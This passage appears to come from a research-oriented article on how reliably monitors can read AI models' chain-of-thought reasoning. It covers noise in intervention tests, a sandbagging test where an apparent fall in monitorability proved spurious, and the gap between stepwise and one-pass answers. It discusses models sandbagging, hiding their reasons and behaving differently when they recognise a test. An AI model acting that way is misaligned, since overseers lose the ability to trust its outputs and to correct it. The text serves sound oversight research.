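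Chance can also distort measurements of monitorability. In an intervention test, the researchers run the model about 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and keep the questions on which the behaviour became more common. But if the change has no effect, chance will still make the behaviour look more common on about half the questions. The test then counts the monitor as missing an influence that never existed. METR found a similar problem with hints that pointed to the right answer.

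Guan and colleagues traced an apparent fall in monitorability to this problem. It occurred during a large training run, on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. They now use some of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few questions showed a real effect after about step 600 to give a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging in response to the change, so the apparent fall was noise and not evidence that it had learned to hide its reasons.

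### Checked in steps, used in one pass

Even a good score applies only to the mode in which the researchers measured it. A company might test a model with long written reasoning, then run it with little or none because that is faster and cheaper. This leaves little or no derivation to check, and the earlier checks are evidence about the new answers only if the model behaves alike in both modes. Amplification has this problem by design, since the trained model answers without writing out steps.

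Longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor, so tests at high reasoning effort will tend to overstate how well a monitor would do at low effort. They are even less informative about answers given without reasoning, where the monitor has no chain of thought to read.

The company could try to measure the gap. If a one-pass answer is bad, then either the stepwise answer to the same question is also bad or the two answers differ. Therefore

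$$P(\text{one-pass answer bad}) \le P(\text{stepwise answer bad}) + P(\text{answers differ})$$

If checks show that 0.1% of stepwise answers are bad, and one-pass answers differ from stepwise ones on 2% of questions, up to 2.1% of one-pass answers could be bad. Most of that limit comes from the disagreement, so a stricter stepwise check would hardly lower it. In Madur's test of moral judgements, GPT-5.5 gave different verdicts with and without reasoning on 6 of 100 scenarios, which would be far too many for an overseer who cares about rare failures.

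When comparing the two modes, a tester can often see that two answers differ without knowing which is right. But the tester needs about 3,000 matching pairs of answers in a row to be 95% confident that the modes differ on fewer than one question in 1,000. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of question in the sample. A model that recognises a test could also give matching answers in both modes during the test and different ones elsewhere.

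Alternatively, a developer can keep the written steps in use. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor, though it used more computation and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". A developer could also let the model answer in one pass but act on the answer only when a separate stepwise run agrees, though the second run cancels most of the savings from answering in one pass. If the answer is a Lean proof, neither precaution is necessary, because the kernel can check the proof however the model produced it.
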